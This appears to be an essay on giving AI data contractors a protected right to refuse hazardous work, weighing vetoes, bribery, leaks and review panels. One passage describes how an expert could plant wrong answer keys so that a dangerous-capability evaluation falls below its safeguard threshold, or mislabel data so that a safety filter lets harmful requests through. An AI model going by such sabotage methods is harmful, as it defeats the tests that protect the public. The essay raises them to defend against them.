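A specialist who is hard to replace could use a veto to get more money, by objecting to a project and then dropping the objection when a better offer comes. *Quotas* reports a similar concern about doctors, that some claim a conscientious objection to avoid stigma or for other selfish reasons. The simplest protection is for the vendor to move objectors to other work at their existing rate and never pay them extra to come back, so that they neither gain nor lose money by objecting. Objectors could still ask the developer for a stronger filter or a limit on how it uses the data, since these would not enrich them.

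A rival company could also pay someone to object. Contractors often work through several vendors, so a worker to bribe would not be hard to find. Under a single veto, one bribed worker can stop any project. If three objections are needed, one bribed worker among the 20 raises the chance of stopping a sound project from 8% to about 25%, so a bribe would still be worthwhile. Someone with access to the facts would therefore have to examine the objections as well as count them.

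Governments may discourage developers from allowing refusal. The Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic showed that a state can punish a company for declining work, and a developer facing that risk may be unwilling to let its contractors decline the same work. A government that wants a capability for its own use is also a poor judge of complaints about it, so an outside body reviewing them would need some independence from the agency buying the model.

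Secretly spoiling data is more dangerous than openly refusing to work on it. A worker who is afraid to object might stay on the project and deliberately supply wrong answers or misleading ratings. The developer may notice and discard them, or may train on them and get a model that is slightly worse at something hazardous. In either case, nobody learns that the worker objected, and the worker has deceived the people paying for the work.

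An expert who secretly supplies wrong answers could seriously distort a test. Suppose five experts each write 20 questions for a dangerous-capability evaluation, and the developer will add safeguards if a model scores 55% or more. The model can answer 60% correctly, but one expert's answer keys are all wrong, so it gets no marks on those 20 questions. Its score falls to 48%, and the developer releases the model without the added safeguards. False labels in safeguard data could also train a filter to allow requests it should block.

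No contractor is publicly known to have secretly spoiled data to weaken a hazardous capability, though a successful attempt would leave little trace. Savulescu and Schuklenk consider a milder worry, that doctors forced to provide a service might do it half-heartedly, and say no data from Sweden or Finland support it. Developers can reduce the risk by having a second expert answer each question without seeing the answer key. They should be careful about dismissing everyone with unusual ratings, because an honest expert who spots a subtle danger will also disagree with the others. An easy way to refuse openly would remove much of the reason for spoiling data in secret.

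Leaks are the other danger, and the unilateralist's curse applies to them even when no one has a formal veto. If 20 people have seen a hazardous answer and each has a 2% chance of publishing it as a warning, the chance that it gets out is 33%, and nobody can take it back. Bostrom and colleagues cite *The Progressive*, an American magazine whose staff worked out the mechanism of the hydrogen bomb in the late 1970s and published it because they believed secrecy kept nuclear policy out of public view.

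A worker can usually report a danger without including the dangerous details. The report could give the project's code name, the dates, the general subject and the kind of help the model gave, but leave out the model's answer. The recipient could then demand the rest from the developer. This works only if the recipient has the power to demand it and somewhere secure to keep it. A contractor whose reports have been ignored through every official channel may feel that only the full answer will convince anyone.

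### Five possible arrangements

No AI developer or data vendor is publicly known to offer contractors a right to refuse hazardous work without losing income. The parts of a workable system do exist, but separately and mostly for other purposes.

| Arrangement | Who decides | Who can appeal | How a developer could evade it | Available to contractors now? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reassignment clause | The worker, for their own work only | The worker, to someone independent of the vendor | Stop inviting objectors, or use a vendor without the clause | Only for distressing material, at some firms |
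| Disclosure of purpose | The developer, which writes the statement | The worker, if the contract provides for it | Describe everything as safety work, or change the use later | Not routinely |
| Expert panel | Specialists who can see the whole project | The worker or the developer, to an outside body | Choose friendly members or withhold facts | None known |
| Outside body | A regulator or other public authority | Either side, to a court | Answer narrowly, or move the work abroad | In part, for breaches of law |
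| Professional code | An association of biologists or security researchers | A member whom it disciplines | Hire people who are not members | None known for training models |

### A clause in the contract

*A Primer on Ethics in Mathematics* (2026) describes how an employee who objects to a task is typically told that this is the job, objects again, and then has to choose between the task and dismissal. The threat of dismissal is enough to make many people with a mortgage or a family comply. A reassignment clause would spare contractors that choice. The contractor would say which task they were declining, without having to prove that their objection was one of conscience, and the vendor would offer other work at the same rate or pay them for a fixed period while it looked for some.

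Protecting objectors' pay would have a modest cost. A biologist working 20 hours a week at $70 an hour earns $1,400 a week, so protecting that pay for four weeks would cost at most $5,600. If one of 20 such biologists objected, paying the full amount would add 5% to the project's wage bill for the month.

Some annotators can already decline work. *Secondary Stakeholders in AI* (2025) quotes Falen, who labels severe mental-health content. When she tells her company that a session is too hard to annotate, it gives her a less taxing one. In *Toward Human Rights Benchmarking for LLMs* (2026), annotators could withdraw at any time without penalty, but they were volunteers and had no pay to lose. Both examples suggest that refusals are easy to administer. To extend Falen's arrangement to hazardous tasks, a vendor would mainly have to accept hazard, as well as distress, as a reason for swapping.

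Retaliation would be the weak point, because a vendor can stop offering a contractor work without dismissing them. An auditor could check for this by comparing objectors' hours in the six months after a refusal with those of similar colleagues. The developer would also have to put the clause in every vendor's contract. SOMO links Google and Microsoft to 15 data vendors each, so either company could otherwise easily move a project to a vendor whose workers had no right to decline it.

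### Saying what the work is for

To use such a clause, contractors would need a short statement of each project's purpose. In it, developers could say whether the work is for training, testing or safeguards, whether that might change, and whom a worker can ask, without revealing the weaknesses of their safeguards.

Contractors can't verify such a statement, so the developer needs to be held to it. The developer could promise in the contract not to move material from testing to training without telling the people who wrote it, and let an auditor check. Otherwise the statement would probably become mere reassurance. Platforms also have a commercial reason to say little. *Locating Risk* notes that giving crowdworkers minimal context and little training helps make the work fast and cheap. Stanford HAI reports that one worker unexpectedly had to classify images of suicide without guidance or informed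 consent. If platforms fail to mention something that obvious, they are unlikely to tell contractors the purpose of a biology exercise.

### A panel that reviews objections

An expert panel could let one worker raise an alarm without giving that worker a veto. Suppose that a single objection sends a project to three specialists, who decide by majority. Because they can see the project's purpose and the model's test results, each has a 10% chance of wrongly rejecting a sound project and an 80% chance of recognising a hazardous one. If they judge independently, they would block about 2% of sound projects, compared with 8% under the three-objection rule. Even if each worker had a 10% chance of noticing a hazard, the panel would stop 79% of hazardous projects, compared with 32% under the three-objection rule.

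These rates are invented, and three experts with the same training may make the same mistakes. The panel would also have to review 64% of sound projects. But the panel has a clear advantage over counting objections, because it can ask for facts that none of the workers has.

The worker would be responsible only for objecting in good faith. The panel reviewing the objection would give written reasons for pausing the project or letting it continue. A senior executive who overruled the panel would have to sign the decision and send it to an outside body. Pauses should expire after a fixed time unless the panel renews them, so that a safety test is not abandoned because nobody reviewed the case.

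The nearest existing scheme is for Microsoft employees. GeekWire reports that the company added a "Trusted Technology Review" to its internal reporting portal in November 2025 and said it would strengthen its reviews of contracts before signing them. According to Neowin's *Microsoft now lets employees raise concerns anonymously*, the new route is for practices that may violate the company's own policies. It might not cover a hazardous project that those policies allow. Microsoft says that reports go to a centralised internal team, so the company is reviewing complaints about itself. DeepMind's staff have asked for an independent ethics body and a right to refuse, but have neither so far.

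For contractors, the panel would have to cover both the vendor and the developer. Thomson Reuters has published advice that contracts should spell out how platform workers can complain, and should provide for independent investigators and a way for buyer and supplier to handle complaints jointly. This would suit a biologist at Mercor quite well, because the vendor controls the biologist's hours and the developer knows what the project is for.

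### An outside body and a professional code

A panel paid by the developer will sometimes need to be overruled, so an outside body could hear appeals, inspect the project and order a pause. Whistleblower laws provide some of these protections, but mostly for breaches of law. For example, the European Commission's AI Office has taken confidential reports of breaches of the AI Act since November 2025. A contractor worried about a lawful project has no equivalent body to turn to that clearly has the power to stop it.

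Workers would also need protection for helping each other, because if three people have to concur, one of them must find the other two. Gitau and colleagues point out that the American AI whistleblower bill does not explicitly protect people who help a colleague make a disclosure, and they propose adding that protection. Without it, whoever organises a joint objection could be the easiest person to punish.

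A professional code would help most with the problem of judgment. If an association of biologists listed the kinds of work its members should not do for AI developers, a contractor could cite the list instead of explaining a private conviction, so the case for refusing would depend less on how articulate the contractor was. *Why Conscience Matters* argues that a profession needs members who will criticise its standards when they go wrong, so the association should let members object to work that is not on the list, and revise the list when those objections prove right.

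The code would also have to say what work members should keep doing. A rule against "helping models with dangerous biology" would cover the people who write tests and label safeguard data, and they might be the first to obey it. A better rule would name the purpose as well as the subject, forbidding members to write or grade training answers that give practical help with mass harm and expressly permitting testing and safeguard work under secure conditions. Developers could still hire non-members, but they would have to explain to a panel or regulator why a model's biology had been checked by people whom other biologists would not recognise as qualified.
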